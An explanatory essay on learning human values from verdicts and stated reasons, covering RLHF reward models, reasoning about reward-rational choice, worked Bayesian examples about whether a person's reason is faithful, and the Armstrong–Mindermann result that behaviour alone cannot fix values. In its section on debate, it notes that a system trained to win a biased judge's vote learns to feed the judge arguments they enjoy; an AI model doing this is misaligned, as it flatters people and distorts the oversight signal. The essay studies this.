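# Learning human values from moral explanations, and the problem of inconsistent and self-serving preferences

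## Verdicts, reasons and the task of learning values

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from data about them, instead of working from a written list of goals. The data can be people's choices, their answers to questions, or their comparisons of two things an AI system did. Most of it records what people judged, and very little records why. People will usually give their reasons if asked, but those reasons may not help, because a person can make up a reason after the fact, contradict it the next day, or pick it because it suits them.

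Suppose Dana hears that her colleague Tom told their manager a report was finished when a third of it was unwritten. She gives a verdict, or judgement on the case, that the lie was wrong. When someone asks why, her stated reason is that people who work together have to be able to rely on each other's word. A system meant to learn Dana's values could use the verdict, the reason, or both.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, partly because values are tangled up with facts. If they are right, we can't replace Dana with a list of rules. "Don't lie" is a short rule, but a system that follows it has to tell a lie from a joke, a bluff at poker and an honest mistake. People can do this without being able to say how. Irving and Askell hope that a system trained on enough human judgements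 would end up with the same "fuzzy access to approximate rules" that people have.

Researchers mostly describe what people value in terms of preferences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Dana's might not match, since she may condemn Tom's lie and still tell her manager a small one most weeks. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% treated principles as the basis of values. They gathered the papers by following citations to four early works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title, so some tilt towards preferences was to be expected, though 82% is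 still a large share.

### What a reward model learns from a verdict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn verdicts into a training objective. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it could work with modern neural networks. They had contractors watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula.

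With language models, annotators compare written answers instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people wrote. They then ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use these verdicts to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

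Suppose the prompt comes from someone in Tom's position, who has a third of a report left to write and wants to know what to tell the manager. Answer A advises owning up. Answer B supplies a smooth excuse. Dana picks A. The link between her pick and the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

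Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same score, the formula gives Dana a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 95% if it is three points ahead. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other. During training, developers search for the scores that make the verdicts people actually gave as probable as possible.

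The formula assumes that every answer has a single score for how good it is, that everyone who gives verdicts uses the same scores, and that people make fewer mistakes as the gap between two scores widens. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

None of this is quite true of people. Their preferences sometimes go in circles. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Dana might prefer a frank answer to a tactful one, the tactful one to a brief one, and the brief one to the frank one, and no set of scores can represent that. Annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the scores. Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily fix this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise verdicts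 alone cannot recover the mix of preferences in a divided group, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted that assumption from the start to allow for slips, supposing that people answer at random 10% of the time however wide the gap is. They also let contractors say that they couldn't compare two clips, and left those answers out of the data. That was sensible for backflips, but it seems less harmless for moral questions, since people may begin to give reasons exactly when they can't compare the options.

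The reward model, then, receives only Dana's verdict that A beat B. She may have picked A because it was honest, because it was shorter, or because it sounded confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards a false answer for its confident tone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals and carry no information about justification.

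Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept for the same reason. A preference only ranks two options, and it could represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to extend the preferences to new cases in ways the person would endorse. Enough verdicts, over varied enough cases, may in principle separate honesty from brevity without anybody asking Dana anything, but verdicts cost money and nobody can collect them on every case.

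### Asking for verdicts or asking for the reasoning

Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, gave an early and clear account of the choice between asking people for their reasons and asking for their verdicts on particular cases. If people can't reliably report the reasoning behind their intuitions about values, researchers can instead ask them many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, and let the system learn a pattern that nobody could put into words. But verdicts can be unreliable too, and Irving and Askell list four sources of unreliable answers.

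One is bias. People judge quickly and favour their own group, so Dana may judge a friend less harshly for the same lie. Another is ignorance. Deciding whether an injury counts as medical malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions may call for more fields than any one person knows. A third is limited capacity to think a question through. Nobody can design a city's best transit system in their head, and Dana can't trace what would happen to her company if everyone reported work as finished a week early.

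The remaining source is that the correct answer may be local. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another. Researchers could find the local answer by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but could miss it by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Small changes in wording can also matter. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's short announcement of the paper, mentions that people's judgements of how wrong an act is can vary with whether the word "morally" appears in the question.

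So Irving and Askell return to reasoning. They suggest asking Dana whether she prefers A or B in light of some argument S, rather than just whether she prefers A or B. This differs from asking her why, because somebody else supplies the argument. Dana considers it and gives another verdict, but her own reason is never recorded.

In debate, their main proposal, two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. This is attractive because a person can often follow and check an argument she would never have come up with. But they warn that debate amplifies the judge's dispositions, good or bad. If Dana is biased against Tom but willing to drop the bias once somebody points it out, debate helps. If she enjoys hearing arguments against him, a system trained to win her vote will learn to provide them.

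The ideal is the answer people would give if they could avoid their biases, knew everything and could think for as long as they liked. Irving and Askell identify it with what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's verdicts and principles fit each other. They are wary of it because actual moral judgement comes from a messy combination of brain areas in which reasoning plays a "restricted but significant role". It is therefore unclear whether Dana's answer describes reasoning that led to her verdict, since reasoning may have played no part in it.

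### Three ways to take Dana's answer

Dana said that people who work together have to be able to rely on each other's word. A listener can take this as a report of what caused her verdict, as a principle she endorses, or as a justification she offers to others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't the reason she acts on. Donald Davidson made the related point in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that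 reason (discussed in Speaks, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, 2004).

Suppose that Tom got the promotion Dana wanted, and that she would have shrugged off the same lie from a friend. Her answer is then false as a report of what caused her verdict. Resentment produced the verdict, and the remark about relying on people came afterwards, so the remark is a post hoc reason. She may be unaware of this rather than lying. The resentment isn't a motivating reason in the strict sense, since Dana never weighed it as a consideration. It is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a reason that explains what somebody did without having guided them.

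Yet she may hold the principle sincerely. If someone reminds her of a lie she told, she winces and agrees that it was wrong too. The principle is also a perfectly good thing to say to the manager or to Tom.

A reason can also be faithful without being a good principle or justification. If Dana says "because it was Tom, and I can't stand him", she names what in fact moved her. But the reason is worthless as a principle, because she wouldn't accept a rule that lies are wrong when Tom tells them, and Tom could hardly accept it as a justification. Or suppose she tells a manager who cares only about the staff handbook that it forbids false reports. That may settle the matter for the manager, even though Dana thinks the handbook is silly and was moved by something else.

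Each reading needs different evidence. To test whether Dana's reason caused her verdict, we can change a fact, such as which colleague is involved, while keeping the lie the same, and see whether her verdict changes. We can test whether the reason is a principle she holds by applying it to cases she hadn't considered, preferably awkward ones, and seeing whether she stands by the results. Dana may still believe in her reason even if a psychologist shows that it played no part in her verdict.

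Whether Dana's answer to Tom works as a justification depends on other people, but not simply on whether they accept it. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) defends the idea that the justifiability of our actions to others is central to morality. In Scanlon's best-known formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. This test depends on the reasons people have to accept or reject a principle, and it doesn't require actual agreement. Dana's answer can therefore be a sound justification even if Tom refuses to accept it. On a view like this, her answer can be informative about morality regardless of what she was actually thinking.

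Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar argument in a footnote. Some psychologists deny that reasons typically cause what people do, but reasons can still serve as justifications, and a system meant to infer *justified* bases for action can use them that way. This seems the best argument for collecting stated reasons from people who don't know their own minds. But a learner that doesn't treat reasons as causes can't use Dana's reason to explain why she condemned Tom. Someone then also has to decide whether her justification is any good, because people can produce justifications that favour themselves.

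Which reading matters most depends on what the system's builders want to align it with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six candidates: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. If the target is revealed preferences, the model should include Dana's resentment because it helps predict what she will do, and faithful reasons are the useful ones. Gabriel criticises that target because people prefer things that harm them, some of their preferences are malicious, and people who have had very little may come to want less.

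Informed preferences are perhaps only a small improvement here. Dana might see her resentment clearly and keep it. Gabriel notes that, on Hume's view, a person can be fully informed, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end, including hurting someone. If the target is values, an AI system should learn from Dana's principle and filter out her grudge against Tom. Gabriel adds that nobody can work out what people ought to do just from what they do or already believe, since they could be mistaken. Their reasons can be mistaken as well as their verdicts, so Dana could be wrong about her principle too, even though it is a better guide for an AI system than her grudge.

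## How a stated reason can narrow down what a person values

Dana's verdict that Tom's lie was wrong fits many principles. She might object to lies because they harm people, as this one probably will, since the manager will plan around a report that doesn't exist yet. She might object to dishonesty as such, whether or not anyone suffers. Or she might think that employees owe the truth to their managers but not to each other. A learner that has only the verdict can't tell which of these principles she holds.

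More verdicts of the same kind don't help much. Most lies at work also harm somebody, so Dana could condemn a hundred of them without showing the learner whether she objects to the dishonesty or the harm. The two principles lead to different verdicts only in unusual cases. Suppose Tom falsely tells a stranger on a train, whom he'll never see again, that he is a marine biologist. Dana should object if she cares about dishonesty itself, but not if she cares only about harm. Inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals from her actions, has the same problem, because many different goals can explain the same actions.

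A learner could look for odd cases, or somebody could just ask Dana why she condemned Tom. If she says "it hurts people", and that really is what moved her, the learner can learn as much from that one short answer as from a great many verdicts.

### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for this sort of inference. They treat whatever a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she is more likely to choose an option the better it serves her values. To use the recipe, a learner needs to know what else she could have chosen. It also needs to translate each option into some course of behaviour by a robot, a step they call grounding. The probability that she chooses the option *c\** is then

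$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here 𝒞 is the set of options, ψ is the grounding, and *r* is the score that her values give to the resulting behaviour. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she picks the better option more often. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so Dana's pick between two answers is a special case.

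The learner doesn't know *r*, so it has to run the formula backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each candidate description *r* of what a person values. It multiplies each probability by how likely the person's choice would have been if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Candidates that made the choice relatively likely become more probable, and the rest become less probable.

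The recipe covers some signals that don't look like choices. Someone who hits a robot's off switch is choosing to stop the robot where it is rather than let it carry on. The learner can infer that carrying on would probably have been worse, and avoid doing the same thing next time.

Jeon and colleagues also give an example of why a learner gets so little from ordinary verdicts. A robot has to cross a room with a rug, and a person prefers the path around it. If she never makes mistakes, the learner can rule out every *r* under which walking over the rug is good. But both paths end at the goal, so the learner can't tell from her choice how much she cares about getting there. Tom's lie is a poor test of Dana's principles for a similar reason, since the principles lead to the same verdict on it.

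The same method works for words, because a speaker chooses them from the other things she could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. Similarly, when Dana says "it hurts people", part of the evidence about what she values is that she could have said "it's dishonest" and didn't.

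The formula assumes that Dana picks her words because of what would happen if a robot acted on them, but she may pick them to sound reasonable or to end the conversation. A low β can't represent these motives, because it treats her choice of words as careless when she may be choosing them carefully for a different purpose.

Getting β wrong makes learning worse even in simpler settings. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that learners do much worse when they overestimate how rational people are. It recommends estimating β from data separately for each kind of feedback, which it found helps even when people's errors are systematic. So a learner shouldn't assume that Dana's reasons and verdicts are equally reliable.

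Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. This is correct only if the signals are independent once we know the person's values. A verdict and the reason given after it often aren't independent in this way. If Dana condemned Tom out of resentment and then looked for a reason to support the verdict, the reason repeats the verdict's mistake, and a learner that multiplies their probabilities will count it twice.

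### Learning from descriptions

A reason like "it hurts people" describes what matters rather than telling a robot what to do. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies the difference between instructions and descriptions, using a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of its features' values, *R*(*a*) = *w* · φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) lists the features of mushroom *a* and *w* lists what each feature is worth. A guide who knows *w* can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spots are worth +1".

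They predicted that whether an instruction or a description is better depends on how long the listener will have to manage alone. An instruction about spotted red mushrooms is ideal at the patch in front of the listener but useless at a patch that has none. To test this, they had 99 participants advise 28 tourists each by choosing messages from menus. Some tourists were visiting only the patch on the screen, while others would go on to one or three patches that nobody had seen yet. Nearly all participants (96 of 99) used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions for tourists with one stop and descriptions for the others.

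Dana's verdict on Tom is more like an instruction that settles one case, while her reason is more like a description that a learner could apply to lies neither of them has thought of. So if we expect an AI system to act unsupervised for a long time, reasons should become more valuable relative to verdicts, provided the reasons are true.

Sumers and colleagues then compared programs that learned from the 2,772 messages. One took each message literally and earned an average of 0.79 per choice at future patches. Another inferred both which values would have led a helpful guide to send the message and how far ahead the guide was thinking, and it earned 0.94. Programs that made a fixed assumption about how far ahead guides think earned 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong model of the speaker reduced the benefit. Most of the improvement came from instructions, which leave more to infer.

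Their theory also predicts that a guide who only wants tourists to pick well will sometimes exaggerate, calling spots +2 when they are really +1. Encouragingly, participants departed from this prediction and regularly chose the true description.

People also describe what matters when nobody gives them a list of options. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired players in a game. One steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, typed whatever feedback they liked. The best program the researchers built to learn from such messages scored 42.8% of the maximum with live teachers, against 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. In a separate test, the researchers combined messages from many teachers and gave the program only one kind at a time. It scored 58.2%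 with descriptions ("I think Yellow is bad"), 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with remarks about what the robot should have done. Because this test mixed teachers, its scores aren't comparable with the 42.8%.

If a message didn't mention a feature, that program lowered its estimate of how much the feature was worth. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended this idea by asking people which of two examples they preferred and which features had mattered. Say someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B because of its smell. The learner assumes that the other features were irrelevant, swaps them between the two mushrooms, and records that she would still prefer the one with A's smell. If the mushrooms have six features and she mentions one, her answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

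In simulations, this method learned the person's values accurately from fewer examples than comparisons alone, especially when only a few features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Participants didn't take significantly longer to describe the important features than to make plain comparisons, and they didn't report finding it significantly harder. Comparing the mushrooms feature by feature did take longer.

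An unfaithful reason could do the most damage here. Suppose Dana prefers answer A to answer B and says that A was more honest, when A's confident tone had in fact swayed her. The learner wrongly attributes her preference to honesty. It also concludes that tone doesn't matter because she didn't mention it, and then creates comparisons that confirm this. Peng and colleagues chose a cautious version of their method, which treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the values it takes in that particular pair. That limits the damage a bit, but every created comparison still depends on her having mentioned everything important.

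*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) also relies on the assumption that people will mention a value if it influenced their choice. The choices are real political ones, in which people divide points among policy options and write down their motivations.

In the mushroom and robot games, the experimenters assigned the values. Participants could look up what spots or yellow were worth, so they didn't have to guess at their own motives, and they had no grudge to hide. The experiments show that a learner can learn a lot from an accurate description, but they can't show how accurately people describe their own moral values.

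In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about one of three topics, such as when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model had assigned to each person's verdict. Across the three topics, with 388 participants in all, the model often predicted verdicts better after an interview than from labelled examples or from a paragraph that people had written about their preferences.

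The study suggests that a five-minute conversation, whether it collects reasons or verdicts, gives a model more information than people think to write down unprompted. It doesn't establish that reasons work better than verdicts on moral questions, because for the stolen loaf, the researchers compared interviews only with the written paragraph. In one of the three interview styles, the model also invented cases and asked for verdicts on them.

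### Finding the principles behind verdicts

How far can a learner get without asking for reasons? Quite far, if its builders tell it what kinds of principle to look for. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how children might work out whose interests count, and for how much, by watching what adults do. In their model, people don't store a separate value for every human being. They put weights on six kinds of relationship, covering oneself, family, one's own group, individuals with whom one exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and people in general. For anyone other than oneself, the value that person *i* puts on person *j* is

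$$\alpha_{i,j} = \phi_{i,j} + \sum_{p} w_i^p\, f^p(i,j)$$

where *f^p*(*i*,*j*) is 1 if relationship *p* holds between them and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the weight that *i* gives to that relationship, and φ covers any feeling that *i* has about *j* in particular.

φ would represent Dana's resentment as a negative number attached to Tom. If the learner's data includes only her judgments of Tom, it can't distinguish a harsh principle from a private grudge. Once the data includes her judgments of a dozen other colleagues, the weights have to fit all of those cases, and the learner can detect the harshness towards Tom that the weights don't explain.

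The model learns quickly because it assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model that infers the group's average and each member's weights together, so one person's judgement is also weak evidence about everyone else in the group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500 (an average of 25 per person), 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, all different and mostly made by its own family and group. It soon estimated its family's and group's weights well, but remained quite uncertain about the other group's.

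The simulated people made their choices according to the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, so the learner started with the right model of human error. Its builders also gave it the right list of principles, but these cover only trade-offs between one person's welfare and another's. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules such as "don't lie" for future work. Without such rules, this kind of learner could not infer that Dana objects to dishonesty as such, however many of her choices it observed.

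Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tested the approach on real people's verdicts from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The model described the possible victims by abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor. It learned from eight verdicts how each visitor weighted those features, then predicted the same visitor's next five. Its predictions improved as the number of other visitors it could learn from rose from 4 to 128, while a version that treated every visitor in isolation didn't improve. Nobody asked the visitors for reasons, but it helped that the dilemmas mixed ages, jobs and numbers of victims at random, which everyday situations don't do.

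Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest a way to take into account what people say about their values. A learner that hears "Family comes first!" could require the weight on family to be higher than the weights on the other principles. But this rules out the possibility that the speaker doesn't live by the slogan. A more careful learner would treat the slogan as evidence with some chance of being wrong.

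### How much is a doubtful reason worth?

The numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that Dana objects to lies because they harm people, and D the hypothesis that she objects to dishonesty itself. Her verdict on Tom fits both, so the learner starts with even odds. This time, when somebody asks her why, she says "it hurts people".

Let *f* be the probability that her reason is faithful, meaning that it names what in fact moved her. If it is faithful, she says "it hurts people" with probability 0.9 under H and 0.1 under D. Otherwise she gives a stock answer, the kind of thing people generally say about lying, and the probability that she says "it hurts people" is 0.7 whichever hypothesis is true. So

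$$P(\text{reason} \mid H) = 0.9f + 0.7(1-f)$$

$$P(\text{reason} \mid D) = 0.1f + 0.7(1-f)$$

At *f* = 0.5, these are 0.80 and 0.40. The answer is twice as likely under H as under D, so the probability of H rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Dana then hears about the marine biologist on the train and says that this lie was wrong too. A person who cares about harm (H) would say so with probability 0.2, and a person who cares about dishonesty itself (D) with probability 0.9, so the verdict is 4.5 times as likely under D. Her reason had favoured H by two to one, so the combined odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of D, and the probability of H drops to 0.31.

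| Probability *f* that the reason is faithful | Probability of H after the reason | Probability of H after the reason and the verdict on the harmless lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

With these numbers, a single well-chosen case outweighs the reason unless *f* is above about 0.84. A case is informative only if the two hypotheses give different probabilities for Dana's verdict. If both gave her a 90% chance of condemning some other lie, her verdict on it would not change the probability of H. The probabilities do differ for the marine biologist, so that case would have been informative whatever Dana answered. If she had said that the lie was fine, the probability of H at *f* = 0.5 would have risen to 0.94.

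Jeon and colleagues generalize this by having the learner ask for the kind of feedback expected to be most informative given its current beliefs. In their tests, asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later, to settle the details, worked best. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Its method targets questions at a feature that earlier examples left unclear and tells people which feature that is.

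Even a doubtful reason can help the learner choose which case to ask about. Before Dana mentioned harm, the learner might have had no cause to ask her about a harmless lie. Her answer can suggest a hypothesis to test even when *f* is close to zero. Someone still has to work out what she meant, since "hurts" could refer to upset, lost money or damaged trust. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes language as too ambiguous to be a reliable signal of what a person wants on its own, so it combines language with demonstrations.

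"It hurts people" is weak evidence partly because so many people would say it anyway. If Dana had said anything else, the probability of H at *f* = 0.5 would have fallen to 0.25, a bigger change than the rise to 0.67. Hearing the same answer again shouldn't count for much either, because Dana may simply have a habit of saying it. A learner that treated five repetitions as independent evidence would put H at 0.97.

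The probability of H therefore depends on *f* and on what people say when they aren't being faithful. A learner that takes Dana at her word will give H a probability of 0.90, but if the true *f* is 0.2, the probability should be 0.56. The error could be larger if people who hate dishonesty as such worry about sounding prim, and so give the stock answer "it hurts people" 90% of the time when they aren't being faithful, compared with 70% for everyone else. At *f* = 0, hearing those words should then *lower* the probability of H, to 0.44.

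A learner could try to estimate *f* from data. In the illustration, it could look at everyone who says "it hurts people" and count how many go on to condemn the harmless lie. The share would be about 27% if their reasons were always faithful and 55% if all of them were stock answers. But this only works if we already trust the other numbers and assume that a verdict on a harmless lie reveals someone's real principle rather than a reflex. The second assumption is normative, meaning that it concerns how behaviour or speech relates to values and can't be supplied by the data alone. A formal impossibility result on inferring preferences shows that no learner can do without an assumption of this kind.

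*Using lying to detect human values* proposes another method, which is to train an AI system to spot when people are lying about facts and then run it on what they say about their values. This relies on the normative assumption that lying about values looks like lying about facts. Even if it does, the method would catch only people who know that their reasons are false. If Dana sincerely believes that she condemned Tom because lies hurt people, she would pass the test, and *f* could still be 0.2. To find out how often sincere people are wrong about their own reasons, researchers have to check those reasons against what actually influenced their judgments.

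## Why behaviour and speech do not settle a person's values

The learner in the last example could not use Dana's words until somebody gave it *f*, the probability that her reason was faithful. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a better learner could not work out *f* and her values from her behaviour alone, however much of it the learner observed. Speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers stated reasons too.

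### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. Her reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what she wants. Her planner, *p*, turns what she wants into a policy, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all her reasoning, along with her biases and mistakes. A learner can observe only π and has to infer *R* from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the learner already knows π perfectly. The learner can then predict what Dana would do even in situations she will never face, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

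The learner still can't infer anything about *R* from this, because any reward function, such as one on which Dana wants only paperclips, can be paired with a planner that outputs exactly what Dana does whatever the reward function is. Such a planner is absurd, but Dana's behaviour can't count against it, because it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To update on Dana's policy, the learner needs to know how likely that policy would be if she had a given reward function:

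$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last term, *P*(*p*), is the probability that people have one planner rather than another, and the learner can't infer it from π. Jeon and colleagues supplied it by assuming that people choose an option more often the better it serves their values. The learner could use the marine biologist's lie to distinguish an objection to harm from an objection to dishonesty only because it assumed that Dana tends to condemn what she objects to. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

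Getting *R* wrong could have very bad consequences. The regret of a course of action is the difference between the reward it earns and the highest reward possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing result showing that, whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. Since every reward function is compatible with Dana's behaviour, the system can't rule that one out.

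### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face this sort of problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, and scientists prefer the simple ones. Perhaps the learner should likewise choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Dana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

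Suppose the sensible account of Dana is that she values honesty and trust but judges Tom too harshly because of her grudge. These five pairs all predict the same behaviour:

| Pair | What Dana wants | How she goes about it | What an AI system serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Honesty and trust | Fairly well, apart from the grudge | Help her be fair to Tom |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Keep her as she is, grudge included |
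| Anti-rational | To do anything except what she does | By always choosing the worst option | Stop her doing whatever she was about to do |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By acting out her policy regardless | Anything at all |
| Reversed | Dishonesty and distrust | By aiming at the opposite of what she wants | Encourage lying |

In the fully rational pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Dana does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair uses the negative of that reward function, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward. In the indifferent pair, the reward function is zero everywhere.

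All three are simple to write down. Any program that produces a compatible pair can be extended to run the planner on the reward function, which gives Dana's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair. The program for each of these is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

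The reversed pair flips the sign of both the sensible planner and the sensible reward function, and the two flips cancel out. The reversed pair is about as complex as the sensible one, so the learner can't use simplicity to decide whether Dana loves honesty or hates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one, so a learner that favours simplicity would reject it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this bias for each product and person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

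This is the weakest part of the argument. Dana's behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible pair's complexity doesn't show that there is a simpler way to generate her behaviour. If her brain combines fairly stable desires with a set of biases, the shortest program for her policy might contain the sensible pair. The fully rational pair would then be slightly longer, because it would have to include that program.

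The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. The sensible pair might be a few symbols shorter, but nothing guarantees this, because a program that searches for the worst option is as short as one that searches for the best. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof in an appendix that penalising programs for long running times doesn't single out the sensible pair either.

### An agent with three buttons

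Armstrong gives a smaller example in the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and somebody else controls a third button, X. H's entire algorithm is to press B(0) repeatedly until the other person presses X, switch to B(1) until the next press of X, then switch back, and shut off after a large number of turns.

H might want to press B(0), in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press B(1), in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or it might always want to do what it is doing, in which case X changes which button gives it pleasure.

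Dana shrugs off a lie when a friend tells it but condemns the same lie when Tom, her rival, tells it. Her reactions fit at least three explanations. She may be easygoing about lies but let her resentment of Tom get the better of her. She may care about honesty but be too fond of her friends to hold them to it. Or she may want to spare her friends and punish her rivals, and be acting efficiently on that wish.

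Several commenters objected to the example. One asked what the values of a retractable pen are, and suggested that the framework doesn't apply to H. The reply was that many human values we haven't examined much behave like H and its buttons, swayed by things that may or may not matter to us. That seems true of Dana, but it makes the objection more worrying, since the framework may not fit her well either.

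Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the idea that a reward function can represent human preferences, partly because people hold values that they can't weigh on a single scale. The theorem in its original form doesn't apply to a learner that drops the reward function, but that learner still has to assume something about how Dana's values, however it represents them, show up in what she does.

### What Dana's words add

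Suppose we fit H with a loudspeaker that plays the words "I want to press B(0)". We then learn only one more fact about H's behaviour. The recording may be accurate, or playing it may be another annoying social obligation.

Dana's remark about relying on each other's word also becomes part of π, and it is consistent with every pair in the table. If she is fully rational in the table's sense, she makes the remark because she wants to say exactly that. If she is indifferent, the remark doesn't express a preference. If she secretly loves dishonesty, she is bad at reporting what she wants, just as she is bad at getting it.

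The learner needs a normative assumption to learn anything from Dana's remark. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that can distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy. One example is the assumption that stated regret is accurate. If Dana snaps at Tom and later says "I shouldn't have done that", the learner concludes that she acted against her own reward function. This rules out the fully rational pair, in which she never acts against her reward function, and the indifferent pair, in which she has nothing to regret. If the learner also assumes that she would mention most of her regrets, it can rule out the anti-rational pair, in which she should regret everything.

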